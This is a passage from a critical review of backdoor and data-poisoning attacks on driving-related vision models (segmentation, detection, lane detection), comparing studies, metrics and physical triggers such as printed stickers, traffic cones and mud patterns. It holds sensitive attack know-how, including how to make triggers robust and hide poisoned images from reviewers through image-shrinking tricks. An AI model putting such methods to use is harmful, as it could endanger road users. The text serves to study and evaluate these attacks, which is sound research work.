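The Cityscapes columns are more persuasive because they come from an independent team and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The ConvNeXt-T scores match those Zhang and colleagues list for a rate of 20 per cent, or 1,400 altered images in BDD100K. At 5 per cent, or 350 images, the four attacks still scored between 88 and 93 per cent. SegFormer resisted BADSEG only slightly, although both versions of IBA scored below 30 per cent on it in Brosch and Maag's tests.

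For the road-to-car attack, the ASR covers only the region where the false car is supposed to appear. A score of 98 per cent means that the model labelled nearly all of that region as car, but it can still label most of the road in the image as road.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks largely preserve the model's performance on ordinary images. This is true of ConvNeXt-T, whose mIoU fell by at most 0.6 points from 63.21 per cent. DeepLabV3 lost 2 to 3 points. PSPNet lost only 1 point in the car-to-road attack but 8 to 10 points in the other three, where its lowest score was 49.09 per cent, compared with 58.88 for a clean version. A developer who had used PSPNet on this dataset before would probably investigate a drop that large.

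The trigger's position matters more for some errors than for others. Moving it off the car lowered the ASR by 24 points for car to road, but only from 94 to 90 per cent for car to person. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. For sidewalk to road, the model relabelled less than half of the sidewalk when the image contained only one copy of the trigger. An attacker who wants to relabel a large surface would need several triggers in view at once, so this attack would be harder to carry out on a real street than one would expect from its score.

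Zhang and colleagues also measured how visible their triggers are, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two images pixel by pixel and rises as they become more alike. Poisoned images scored about 40 for the car-to-road attack and about 25 for IBA. But this measure averages over the whole picture, so an image with a small but obvious mark can still score well. It also doesn't cover the label map, where a car labelled as road is as easy to spot as in any other attack.

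### One marked car, or only a red one

The attacks in the table affect a whole class. BADSEG also has two selective forms, which Zhang and colleagues tested with cars as the victim class.

The first, the instance-level attack, affects only the object that carries the trigger. In a street with five cars, the model labels the marked one as road and the other four as cars. The earlier OFBA also tied the error to the marked object, but that object could belong to any class. With one marked car per image, the ASR on BDD100K was 90.76 per cent for car to road and 89.34 per cent for car to person, only about four points lower than when all cars were marked.

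This ASR counts only the pixels of the marked car, so it doesn't measure whether the other cars keep their label. The poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) measures this indirectly, because the unmarked cars count as non-victim pixels here and the PBA should fall if they vanish too. Cars are one class among 19, so losing them all would lower the PBA by up to about 5 points, plus some further loss from a lower score for road. The measured PBA was 64.21 per cent, higher than the clean model's mIoU on ordinary images, so most of the other cars evidently kept their label.

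In the same experiment, the model with the single-car backdoor scored 64.56 per cent on ordinary images, more than a point above the clean model. A backdoor shouldn't improve a model, so differences of about a point between two training runs are probably noise.

The second form is the conditional attack, in which the trigger works only if the scene also meets another condition. Zhang and colleagues chose red cars as the condition because BDD100K contains enough of them. The backdoored model should label cars as road when the trigger is on a red car, and label them correctly when the same trigger is on a car of another colour. The attack success rate was between 90 and 92 per cent for car to road and between 95 and 99 per cent for car to person. The lower figures come from a test in which only 1 per cent of the poisoned samples met the condition and carried the trigger.

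A backdoor like this would be harder to find by testing, because even someone who knew the trigger would see nothing wrong if they tried it on a white car.

However, the published scores don't establish that the condition works. Establishing this would require a second ASR, for marked cars that aren't red, which should be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues show the intended behaviour in example pictures, but apart from the usual accuracy scores they report only the ASR for cases that meet the condition. A model that responded to all marked cars, whatever their colour, could have achieved the same ASR.

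### Why some classes are harder to erase

Nearly all of these results use cars as the victim class, and cars are the easiest object to hide. When Zhang and colleagues kept road as the target and changed the victim, the ASR on ConvNeXt-T ranged from 94 per cent down to 1 per cent. They attribute this to some classes being rare in the dataset, so that the model trains on few poisoned examples of them, and to some being less similar to road.

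As a rough test of the first reason, the table shows the ASR beside the number of outlined objects that Yu and colleagues list for BDD100K's segmentation-tracking videos.

| Victim class (target: road) | ASR | Outlined objects |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 94.28% | 93,000 |
| Bicycle | 79.68% | 1,400 |
| Bus | 78.50% | 4,000 |
| Person | 74.98% | 22,000 |
| Truck | 72.64% | 7,600 |
| Rider | 40.54% | 894 |
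| Motorcycle | 40.51% | 369 |
| Train | 1.43% | 117 |

These counts are only a stand-in for the data Zhang and colleagues used. They come from video, so the same car is counted in frame after frame. But Yu and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in the still images with segmentation labels: almost 60,000 cars, a few hundred riders and motorcycles, and a few dozen trains.

Rarity fits the results at both ends of the table but not in the middle. Cars are by far the most common class and the most vulnerable, and the three rarest classes are the three most resistant, in order of rarity. But the dataset has about 16 times as many people as bicycles, and the attack erased bicycles slightly more successfully. Riders are only somewhat rarer than bicycles, yet their ASR is half as high. Rarity seems to matter mostly below some minimum number of examples, and even there it can't be the whole explanation.

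According to Patel and colleagues, trains appear in only 47 of BDD100K's 7,000 training images. An attacker who wants the model to label trains as road can therefore relabel trains in at most 0.7 per cent of the images, whatever the nominal poisoning rate. The 1.43 per cent result is also unreliable, because only seven of the 1,000 validation images contain a train.

The clean model that Patel and colleagues trained on BDD100K had an IoU of zero for trains, meaning it never labelled a train pixel correctly. If the model in the backdoor experiment was equally bad at recognising trains, the attack had no correct "train" labels to overwrite, and the low ASR would be weak evidence that trains are hard to hide.

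Cityscapes would be a better dataset for testing this, because the model that Patel and colleagues trained on it had clearly learned what trains look like. It reached an IoU of 72 per cent for trains, even though they are rare in Cityscapes as well. *Semantic Information for Object Detection* (2023) counted 118 in the part of the training set that it used, or 0.3 per cent of all objects.

### Does similarity to the target matter?

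The second reason depends on how a network represents classes internally. Before a segmentation model assigns a label, it turns each pixel into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the pixel and its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues average these vectors over all the pixels of a class to get a class centre $\mu$, and then measure the distance between the centres of two classes $i$ and $j$:

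$$d(i,j) = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_2$$

A short distance means that the model represents the two classes similarly, so poisoned training shouldn't have to change much to turn one into the other. On ConvNeXt-T, car and road are the second-closest of all 171 pairs, after building and vegetation. Cars don't look like asphalt, but they are nearly always surrounded by road, and the features likely include that context. Riders and trains are far from most other classes.

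Zhang and colleagues found that, across the eight victim classes, closer pairs had a higher ASR, which they take as support for the similarity explanation. But the closest victim, the car, is also the most common one, and the isolated riders and trains are among the rarest. A model that has seen few trains may also represent them poorly. Because the classes differ in both distance and frequency, this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

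A different experiment by the same team separates the two better. They kept the car as the victim and changed the target, so the distance varied while the number of victim pixels stayed the same. Across 11 stuff classes, the ASR stayed between 90.58 per cent (wall) and 94.28 per cent (road), whereas it should have fallen steeply for distant targets if similarity were important. Sky reached 92.50 per cent. Vegetation reached 94.27 per cent, higher than pole and building, although both are closer to car.

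The results for object classes are even harder to reconcile with the idea. The model labelled cars as trains 92.81 per cent of the time and as riders 91.63 per cent of the time. So a rare, isolated class can be a good target even though it is a difficult victim. This makes sense if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. Relabelling cars as trains produces many false "train" pixels because the dataset contains many cars, while relabelling trains as road produces very few false "road" pixels.

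Similarity may still matter for victim classes that are less common than cars. Zhang and colleagues tested each class at its natural frequency, so their experiments can't show whether it does. One way to find out would be to remove cars from the training set until they are as rare as riders, then repeat the attack.

Bicycles were easier to erase than people, though by only five points, and this is hard to explain. Bicycles are much rarer than people, which predicts that they should be harder to erase. Class similarity doesn't obviously explain the result either, because person is closer to road than bicycle is on DeepLabV3 and PSPNet. On ConvNeXt-T, the model under attack, neither person and road nor bicycle and road is among the 20 closest class pairs, but its ranking of pairs broadly resembles those of the other two models.

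In *ConSeg*, Abbasi and colleagues made an argument about context that could help explain the low score for riders, since a patch of road on top of a bicycle or motorcycle conflicts with what the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A class's resistance to attack can vary between datasets. In Cityscapes, ConSeg made models label more than 94 per cent of rider pixels as road. Riders are about 3 per cent of the objects counted in Cityscapes, compared with 0.7 per cent in the BDD100K videos, but the trigger and image size also differed, so the larger share of riders may not be the cause.

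Attacks can also erase people at much higher rates than the 75 per cent in the table. Brosch and Maag tested BADSEG on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs mostly show one or a few prominent objects, with person as the victim class. DeepLabV3+ labelled 92.14 per cent of person pixels as background, and SegFormer 95.78 per cent. Background may be an unusually easy target in this dataset because it is a single class covering everything outside the 20 named object classes. OFBA exceeded 98 per cent on both models, while IBA and ConSeg stayed below 17 per cent. BADSEG and OFBA both put the trigger on the victim, which may be why they still work when the rest of the picture has little consistent context.

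The reverse happened with cars, which BADSEG turned into road on BDD100K and Cityscapes but not on ADE20K.

### Transformers and the Segment Anything Model

Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer evidently does not protect against BADSEG. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks on BDD100K with the transformers ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-T. The ASR was between 90 and 98 per cent for the four class-wide attacks and between 89 and 92 per cent for the selective ones. The mIoU on ordinary images was at least 61.98 per cent.

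Swin-T was the most vulnerable of the three transformers in every test, usually by one to four points. Zhang and colleagues point out that it processes the image in small windows, much as a convolutional network does, so it picks up a small local trigger reliably. ViT-B and DeiT-S relate every part of the image to every other part, which may dilute the trigger's signal. Lan and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, attributing SegFormer's vulnerability to its wide context. Both explanations could be right, since IBA's trigger has to affect the car from a distance, while BADSEG's car-to-road trigger is on the car itself. But neither team tested its explanation directly, and the differences between the three transformers are small.

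When a user clicks on a point or draws a box, Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns a mask, the outline of the object at that place, without classifying it. Because SAM assigns no classes, an attacker can't make it label a car as road. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small version of its successor, SAM 2, to make one of three mistakes when the trigger is present: distort the mask, erase it, or produce a mask where there is no object. They reported success rates of 91.34, 90.82 and 91.66 per cent, respectively.

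Zhang and colleagues got these figures from LabPicsV1, not from street scenes. The dataset's 2,187 images mostly show materials in transparent laboratory vessels. The experiment shows that someone can plant a backdoor in a model of this type, but it doesn't estimate how often a driving system built on SAM would fail.

Patel and colleagues built one such system by combining SAM's image encoder, which turns a picture into features, with a second network that they trained on street scenes. The system reached an mIoU of 76.27 per cent on Cityscapes and 64.74 per cent on BDD100K, but it processed only five images per second. They left the encoder unchanged during training and adjusted only 26.9 million of the system's 664 million parameters, so poisoned street images could plant a backdoor only in those 26.9 million.

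Tampering with the encoder itself would be a separate attack. If an attacker had done this before Patel and colleagues downloaded the encoder, their training on street scenes would not have altered it. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues cites attacks on image classifiers in which a backdoor in a pretrained encoder carried over to models built on it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this with SAM and a street-scene model.

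## What the benchmark scores measure, and where studies disagree

Nearly all the results so far are attack success rates (ASR), which count pixels. A vehicle has to avoid whole cars and people, and the number of pixels they cover varies greatly with distance.

Suppose a street image contains five cars. One is close and covers 40,000 pixels, and the other four are far away and cover 500 each. If the trigger makes the model label only the near car as road, the attack success rate (ASR), measured by pixels, is 40,000 / 42,000, or 95 per cent, even though the model misses only one car. If the model instead mislabels only the four distant cars, the ASR is below 5 per cent.

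### Counting cars instead of pixels

Cordts and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed the Cityscapes benchmark, because large objects dominate the ordinary intersection over union. They added an instance-level version, which gives more weight to the pixels of small objects and less to those of large ones. The same idea works for attacks:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{object}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m}{n_m}$$

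Here $M$ is the number of victim objects in the test images, $n_m$ is the number of pixels in object $m$, and $s_m$ is the number of those pixels that the model labels as the target class. In the example, the score is 20 per cent when the near car vanishes and 80 per cent when the distant cars do. Cityscapes outlines cars and people individually, so researchers could calculate the score from the existing labels.

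A score of 60 per cent on this average could mean that the model erased three in five cars completely, or that it erased 60 per cent of every car, leaving part of each one for the planning software to detect and avoid. It would help to also report how many objects vanish almost entirely. That count should include cars labelled as sidewalk when the attacker wanted road, since they are also missing from the map.

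Counting pixels gives nearby objects more weight in the attack success rate (ASR), which is partly sensible. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so a car that covers 500 pixels is about nine times as far away as a similar one that covers 40,000. If the near car is 8 metres away, the distant one is about 72 metres away. If both are stationary, a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h has a time to collision of 0.6 seconds for the near car and 5.2 seconds for the distant one. The near car is nine times as urgent by this measure but gets 80 times the weight. The ASR also doesn't depend on lane, speed or direction, so the near car gets the same extra weight even if it is parked at the kerb and the distant one has stopped in the lane ahead.

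Large classes can hide small ones in the same way. Lan and colleagues reported a single ASR of 86 per cent for an attack that made the model label cars, people and sidewalks as road. In separate attacks at the same poisoning rate, the ASR was 93 per cent for sidewalks but 75 per cent for people, so the combined score is a poor guide to how many people disappeared. Abbasi and colleagues listed each victim class separately in a similar test, which is much more informative.

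The mIoU has the opposite bias because it gives every class equal weight. A rare class such as train counts as much as road, even if the test images contain few train pixels.

### What the test images leave out

Shrinking the images removes much of the difficulty with distant objects, because it leaves them with very few pixels. Cityscapes images measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Lan and colleagues halved both dimensions, which reduces a car covering 500 pixels to 125. At the 256 by 256 pixels that Abbasi and colleagues used, the same car covers about 16. Results at that size mostly reflect large, nearby objects.

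In the standard test, researchers also paste the trigger into every image. The ASR therefore estimates how much of the victim class vanishes once the trigger is in view, not how often a vehicle would encounter the trigger or how long it would appear large enough to work.

The images are also separate stills, whereas a vehicle's camera films the same car many times as it approaches. Over a two-second approach, an ASR of 50 per cent could mean that the car flickers in and out of the label map or that it is missing for the whole last second, which are very different failures. A test on video could report the longest unbroken period for which an object is missing and its distance at the time.

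A lead of two or three percentage points in published scores doesn't establish that one attack is better than another. Lan and colleagues repeated their main distance test three times per setting and found standard deviations of about 1 to 5 percentage points. Most other results are single figures with no estimate of uncertainty.

### IBA on SegFormer: 98 per cent or 29

Studies disagree most about IBA on the transformer SegFormer, which learned the backdoor readily in the original study but hardly at all when Brosch and Maag repeated the attack. Both teams poisoned 10 per cent of Cityscapes and relabelled cars as road, but their experiments differed in many other ways.

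| | Lan and colleagues | Brosch and Maag |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer version | B0, the smallest | B5, the largest |
| Image size | 1,024 × 512 | 2,048 × 1,024; no shrinking mentioned |
| Training recipe | taken from the PSPNet paper | based on a public code library |
| ASR, IBA with NNI | 95.88% | 26.43% |
| ASR, IBA with PRL | 97.89% | 28.71% |

The results rule out some explanations for the low PRL score. SegFormer-B5 isn't immune to backdoors, since it learned ConSeg and all four versions of BADSEG at 86 to 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues backdoored three other transformers with BADSEG at similar rates, so transformers in general don't resist backdoors. Differences in the trigger's distance from the car can't easily explain the score, because PRL never lost more than seven points with distance in the original tests on DeepLabV3.

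A failed training run could explain one of the two low IBA scores, but not both. On ordinary images, the worst of the eight poisoned SegFormer models in the re-test had an mIoU of about 48 per cent, against 80 per cent for a clean model. Brosch and Maag don't say which attack was used on that model. The average over all eight was 75.80 per cent, so the other seven must have averaged almost 80. At least one of the two IBA models therefore performed well on ordinary images and still didn't learn the backdoor.

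The relative size of the trigger is a more promising explanation. Both teams used a picture with the same number of pixels. If Brosch and Maag kept the images at full size, their picture covered only a quarter as much of the scene. OFBA's checkerboard also has a fixed number of pixels, and on SegFormer it reached only 45 per cent with Cityscapes but 98 per cent with the smaller images of PASCAL VOC. BADSEG, which scales its trigger to the object or scene, worked on both datasets. However, DeepLabV3+ learned IBA despite the relatively small picture, so size can't be the whole explanation unless SegFormer-B5 needs a larger trigger. Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC also differ in their classes and typical scenes.

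The published experiments can't separate the effects of model size, image size and training recipe, because all three changed together. Someone would have to train SegFormer B0 and B5 on the same poisoned images with the same recipe, then repeat this with a larger trigger. Until then, it is unsafe to conclude that SegFormer is either resistant or especially vulnerable to IBA.

### Figures that can't all be right

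There is also reason for caution about some figures in the original IBA study. In an additional distance test at a 1 per cent poisoning rate, Lan and colleagues list four scores for each attack and model. Every SegFormer score is 2.30 times the corresponding DeepLabV3 score for the baseline attack, 1.55 times for NNI and 1.33 times for PRL. Separate measurements that vary by a point or more would not produce such constant ratios. The SegFormer figures look as if someone calculated them from the DeepLabV3 figures, and the study does not explain the pattern.

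The accuracy scores have a similar problem. The study's 21 values of poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) for DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC match, in order and to two decimal places, the 21 values of clean benign accuracy (CBA) for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. The datasets, poisoning rates and metrics all differ, so at least one set must be wrong.

This doesn't overturn the main finding about DeepLabV3, because the re-test on DeepLabV3+ produced nearly the same attack rates. No similar independent re-test supports the high SegFormer rates.

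The other studies contain smaller inconsistencies. For two of the four main BADSEG attacks, Zhang and colleagues say their automatic search chose one trigger, but their later comparisons list the same headline ASR beside a different trigger. The alternatives scored within two points of each other, so the discrepancy matters more for replication than for the conclusion. Brosch and Maag attribute a 99.71 per cent result on PASCAL VOC to OFBA in their table but to ConSeg in their text. The table is more likely to be right, since it lists a separate score of 16.12 per cent for ConSeg.

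### HBA, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K

HBA looks either strong or nearly useless, depending on the study.

| Study | Dataset | Trigger | Images poisoned | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ADE20K | border line | nearly 20% | 78–83% |
| Lan and colleagues | Cityscapes | border line | 5% | 35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | BDD100K | border line | not given | 18% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Cityscapes | object or surface in the scene | 10% | 74–96% |

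None of the three later teams repeated the original experiment. All changed the dataset and the classes, two also used different models, and at least two poisoned a smaller share of the images. The high scores in the last row come from the very small images described above. The low scores are good evidence that HBA's line doesn't transfer easily to street scenes, but they don't contradict the original result.

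A difference in training set size likely explains IBA's apparent failure on PASCAL VOC. Lan and colleagues used an enlarged set of 10,582 images, while Brosch and Maag used the original 1,464, so the same 10 per cent poisoning rate meant about 1,058 altered images in the first study and 146 in the second.

| Study and poisoning rate | Images altered | ASR, NNI | ASR, PRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, 1% | about 106 | 12.34% | 29.86% |
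| Brosch and Maag, 10% | about 146 | 12.21% | 15.03% |
| Lan and colleagues, 2% | about 212 | 15.90% | 35.41% |
| Lan and colleagues, 10% | about 1,058 | 97.99% | 98.12% |

The scores compared here are for DeepLabV3 in the original study and DeepLabV3+ in the re-test. At similar numbers of altered images, the two studies agree closely on NNI and less well on PRL. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the training set. The number of altered images isn't enough on its own either, since about 149 on Cityscapes produced scores of 82 per cent with NNI and 92 per cent with PRL.

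It is less clear that a shortage of poisoned images explains the failure on ADE20K. Ten per cent of its 20,210 training images is about 2,000, yet every attack in the re-test stayed at or below 5 per cent. The explanation depends on how many of those images contained cars, which Brosch and Maag don't report. They refer readers to a theoretical analysis of the failure in their appendix, but the proofs there don't mention ADE20K.

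They also give no ASR for a clean model on ADE20K, so some of the 2 to 5 per cent could be ordinary confusion between cars and road. Li and colleagues did test clean models in their successful ADE20K experiment, and those models never labelled a person as a palm. Researchers could investigate why one attack worked and the others failed by running HBA's line trigger on cars and road, or IBA on people and palms.

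### A hidden trigger beside an obvious false label

Papers on backdoors also try to measure stealth, meaning how hard the poisoned data is to notice. Zhang and colleagues use three scores that compare an image before and after the attacker adds the trigger. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the simplest:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

In the formula for peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares features from a neural network and is meant to approximate human judgement.

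A small mark has little effect on the PSNR. A sticker that covers 0.1 per cent of the image and changes each pixel there by half the full range gives a PSNR of 36, above the value of 35 that Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence of superior stealth. In a BDD100K image, such a sticker would be about 30 pixels wide, and a person could easily see it. Zhang and colleagues' attack scores 52 when a single car carries a trigger and 40 when every car does, but marking fewer cars doesn't make the remaining mark any fainter.

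SSIM scores barely differ between the two attacks, at 0.9871 for IBA's cartoon cat and 0.9874 for BADSEG's much fainter road-to-car trigger. LPIPS, where lower means more similar, separates them better, at 0.0426 for IBA and 0.0167 for BADSEG.

The PSNR formula also casts doubt on the HBA re-test on BDD100K. Zhang and colleagues report a PSNR of 10.74 for HBA, which is possible only if the trigger changes at least 8 per cent of the image. A line as thin as the original would cover about 1 per cent. Either their line was much thicker or they calculated PSNR differently, so the 18 per cent ASR may not apply to the original trigger.

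PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS don't cover the label map. Li and colleagues' wall-trigger attack changes only the labels, so it would get the best possible scores on all three (infinite PSNR, an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0), although anyone who opened the label maps would find every person marked as a palm.

Abbasi and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini whether training samples showed signs of a backdoor attack. The chatbots flagged 80, 60 and 100 per cent of the IBA samples, respectively, but none from HBA or ConSeg. All these rates are multiples of 20 per cent, as they would be with only five samples per attack. The published description leaves out whether the chatbots saw the label maps and how often they flagged clean samples. The test suggests that a cartoon cat looks suspicious in a street photograph, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer would miss a car labelled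 as road.

### What a better test would report

A better protocol would keep the ASR, so that new results can be compared with old ones, and add the share of victim objects that vanish almost completely. Researchers could break this share down by class and distance, and run the same images through a clean model to count the objects it misses anyway. With video, they could also measure time to collision and how long each object disappears. They should also publish the number of poisoned images that contain the victim class, the image size, the trigger's size relative to the scene, and the results of several training runs.

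Researchers could test stealth by mixing poisoned image–label pairs into an ordinary delivery of labeled data and having annotators check it within a realistic time limit. They would measure the share of poisoned pairs the annotators catch and the share of clean pairs they wrongly reject.

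## Tests with printed signs and real objects in front of real cameras

Almost all the attack success rates (ASR) so far come from triggers that researchers pasted into image files. On a street, a camera must detect the trigger from a distance, at an angle and in whatever light there is. In 2017, Gu and colleagues showed that a physical trigger can work by putting a Post-it note on a stop sign, but they tested it with a single photograph. Later tests used video, moving vehicles and everyday objects.

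### A cartoon cat beside the road

Lan and colleagues tested IBA outdoors on models trained on Cityscapes. They printed their Hello Kitty picture on a sheet 841 millimetres wide and high, put it on roads, trees and roadside posts, and filmed the scenes with and without it. (The main text gives the size as 840 mm², a square less than three centimetres across, but this must be a misprint, since the appendix gives the larger size.) They tested three DeepLabV3 models, each trained with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, on 265 frames from the videos.

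| Version of IBA | ASR, pasted trigger | ASR, printed sheet outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.31% | 60.23% |
| NNI | 87.06% | 63.51% |
| PRL | 95.14% | 64.29% |

The printed sheet made the models label well over half of the car pixels as road, so the backdoor also works with a real object. But the two refined versions lost most of their advantage over the baseline. PRL led it by 23 points with a pasted trigger and by only 4 outdoors. Both refinements strengthen the link between the trigger and the cars, which doesn't help when the model fails to recognise the sheet. If that happened in about a third of the frames, all three versions would have similar scores. This is a guess, because Lan and colleagues don't give results frame by frame.

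Lan and colleagues used the output of a clean DeepLabV3 model, rather than hand-made labels, as the ground truth for the 265 frames. This probably explains why the backdoored models reached an mIoU of 88 per cent on frames without the sheet, compared with about 73 per cent on Cityscapes. Two models of the same design, trained on mostly the same images, tend to make the same mistakes, so their outputs match each other more closely than either would match a human annotator's labels. Lan and colleagues instead attribute the difference in mIoU to the filming conditions.

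The ASR has a related problem. In the example that Lan and colleagues show, the reference labels come from the take without the sheet. They tried to keep the camera angle the same, but any shift between takes would leave some "car" labels on pixels that now show road. A backdoored model that correctly labelled those pixels as road would be counted as fooled. Lan and colleagues could have measured this effect by running the clean model on the frames with the sheet, but they report no such figure.

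Lan and colleagues also don't report the number of separate scenes, the distances or the angles. Neighbouring video frames look nearly the same, so the 265 frames could come from only a few places. They say the attack worked at different camera angles and light levels, and support this with example pictures. Tests on other driving tasks measured these factors directly.

### Why a printed pattern stops working

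In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) backdoored object detectors so that a trigger makes them either fill the image with false boxes or miss nearly everything in it. Their attacker controls the whole training process, like the dishonest firm in BadNets. For the physical test, they trained YOLOv5, a fast and widely used detector, on COCO, a collection of more than 100,000 everyday photographs.

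Several triggers were filmed from five angle zones and five distance zones, with 100 frames per zone. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| What varied | Trigger | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Zone 4 | Zone 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, 15° to 165° | Hello Kitty pattern | 14.68% | 64.29% | 92.94% | 61.90% | 14.76% |
| Angle, 15° to 165° | Real basketball | 58.45% | 84.96% | 91.53% | 86.32% | 60.03% |
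| Distance, 1 to 5 m | Hello Kitty pattern | 52.43% | 84.26% | 24.10% | 3.93% | 0.00% |
| Distance, 1 to 5 m | Real basketball | 53.69% | 96.01% | 98.01% | 86.67% | 40.50% |

The two decimals are odd, because 100 frames can only give whole percentages. The study also doesn't say which of its two attacks the table covers. Even so, the table clearly shows that the flat picture works from the front at close range and fails almost everywhere else.

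Simple geometry accounts for much of this. The width of a flat sheet in the image, in pixels, is roughly

$$w = \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{Z}$$

where $W$ is the sheet's real width, $Z$ its distance, $\theta$ the angle by which the camera is off to the side, and $f$ a constant of the camera. Distance shrinks the whole sheet evenly, whereas a view from the side distorts it. At 75 degrees to the side, which corresponds to the outer ends of the angle test, the sheet shrinks to about a quarter of its width but keeps its height. The cat's outlines are then in different proportions from those the network learned.

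In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of trigger size, using pasted triggers. They trained a detector on a trigger patch of one size and resized the patch in the test images. The attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time at the original size and about 70 per cent at twice the width, but less than 10 per cent at a fifth of the width. The attack evidently suffers more when the trigger looks too small than when it looks too large.

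Five metres is very close for a road vehicle, since a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in just over a third of a second. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't give the size of their printed triggers, and a larger print would look the same from farther away, so the zero in the last zone doesn't show that a roadside poster would fail at that distance.

### Why the basketball did better

A basketball looks round from every side, so moving the camera changes its outline much less than it changes a flat sheet's. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues also trained the model differently for this trigger. They used an image generator to put many slightly different basketballs into the training images, whereas each printed trigger looked the same throughout. With one fixed basketball pattern instead, the attack succeeded in only 48 per cent of frames on average across the angles and 38 per cent across the distances,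 about as poorly as with the cat. The basketball motif therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The solid shape or the varied training images could, but the experiment changed both at once.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence that varying the trigger during training helps a backdoor work across the image. They photographed a real mug from many sides and pasted the photographs into COCO images at different sizes and positions. Averaged over six attack goals, the backdoor succeeded 94 per cent of the time with the mug in a default position and 91 per cent across positions throughout the image. When they trained with a fixed patch that was always in the same corner, the backdoor also succeeded 94 per cent of the time there, but only 21 per cent on average across all positions.

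Liu and colleagues report no test with a live camera, although they call their attack practical and say that cameras can reliably activate it. Every mug in the test images is a pasted photograph, without the blur, shadows or colour changes that come with filming a real one. The attack also requires poisoning 30 or 70 per cent of the training images, depending on the goal. A data supplier would struggle to hide that, and Liu and colleagues instead assume that the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to use.

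Ordinary objects vary in appearance, which makes them harder triggers for a model to learn, as with HBA's walls. But this variety probably helps the trigger work in front of a camera, because a model that has learned to respond to many versions of an object is more likely to recognise a new one.

### Traffic cones on the road

Lane detection was the first driving task other than sign recognition to be tested with a physical backdoor. A lane detector finds the lane markings that the vehicle steers by. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one standing and one lying on its side, at a particular place beside the lane.

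They pasted the cones into images from TuSimple, a public lane-detection dataset with 3,626 training images, and changed the lane labels to point in the wrong direction. They then measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction each model predicted. With the cones present, this angle averaged between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees for four types of backdoored model, compared with 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for clean models on the same kind of image. Altering twenty images, about half a per cent of the training set, was enough to produce average angles of 16 to 25 degrees.

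Han and colleagues also designed a version that a label reviewer would find much harder to notice. Training software usually shrinks large photographs first, and an attacker can prepare an image whose content changes when it is shrunk. At full size, the reviewer sees an ordinary road with correct lane lines and no cones. The shrunken copy that the model trains on shows the cones on a road that bends the other way, so the labels no longer fit. These images produced average angles of 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker must anticipate how the software shrinks images, and a reviewer who looked at the shrunken copies could still spot the attack.

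Han and colleagues ran road tests with a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one test the smaller vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees at the roadside. Of all the tests described here, these come closest to normal driving, and they show that such an accident can happen. But Han and colleagues present the results only as pictures and videos, without saying how many runs they made or how many failed, so the failure rate is unknown.

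Their introduction mentions a success rate of about 96 per cent on the dataset, but it is unclear where this figure comes from. In an appendix, they describe the measured success rates as very low. They reject the measure because it averages over all the lane lines in view, while the attack shifts only those of the vehicle's own lane, so the angles are better evidence.

### Mud, weather and a dirty lens

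Two years later, in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well cones work as triggers when the viewpoint and weather change. They simulated these changes by editing TuSimple images. They compared the cones with their own attack, BadLANE, whose trigger is a scatter of brown pixels that resembles mud and varies in shape and position across training images. The table gives the ASR for LaneATT, one of their four models, when the attack shifts all the lane lines sideways.

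| Condition | Traffic cones | Mud pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94.18% | 94.43% |
| Different position | 55.30% | 86.52% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.10% | 94.41% |
| Sunlight | 51.36% | 92.03% |
| Shadow | 52.41% | 94.07% |
| Rain | 78.55% | 93.78% |
| Snow | 60.29% | 92.42% |

The cones did even worse than these figures suggest. On another model, a plain white square scored about 53 per cent in every condition, including the one used in training. This constant score suggests that the model ignored the square and that an attack that fails completely still scores about 53 per cent on this measure. If so, the cone backdoor failed completely in sunlight or shadow. When the attack was meant to delete the lane lines instead of shifting them, the cones averaged only 40 per cent on LaneATT, against 97 per cent for mud.

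The backdoored model in BadLANE tolerated the kinds of variation that its poisoned training data contained, which fits the results for the basketball and the mug. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced the mud with a brown square in a fixed position, the average ASR under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size fell from 92 to 71 per cent. When they kept the mud but left out a training step that exposes the trigger to different weather, the average ASR under weather changes fell from 93 to 83 per cent, while the average for position, shape, viewpoint and size stayed almost the same.

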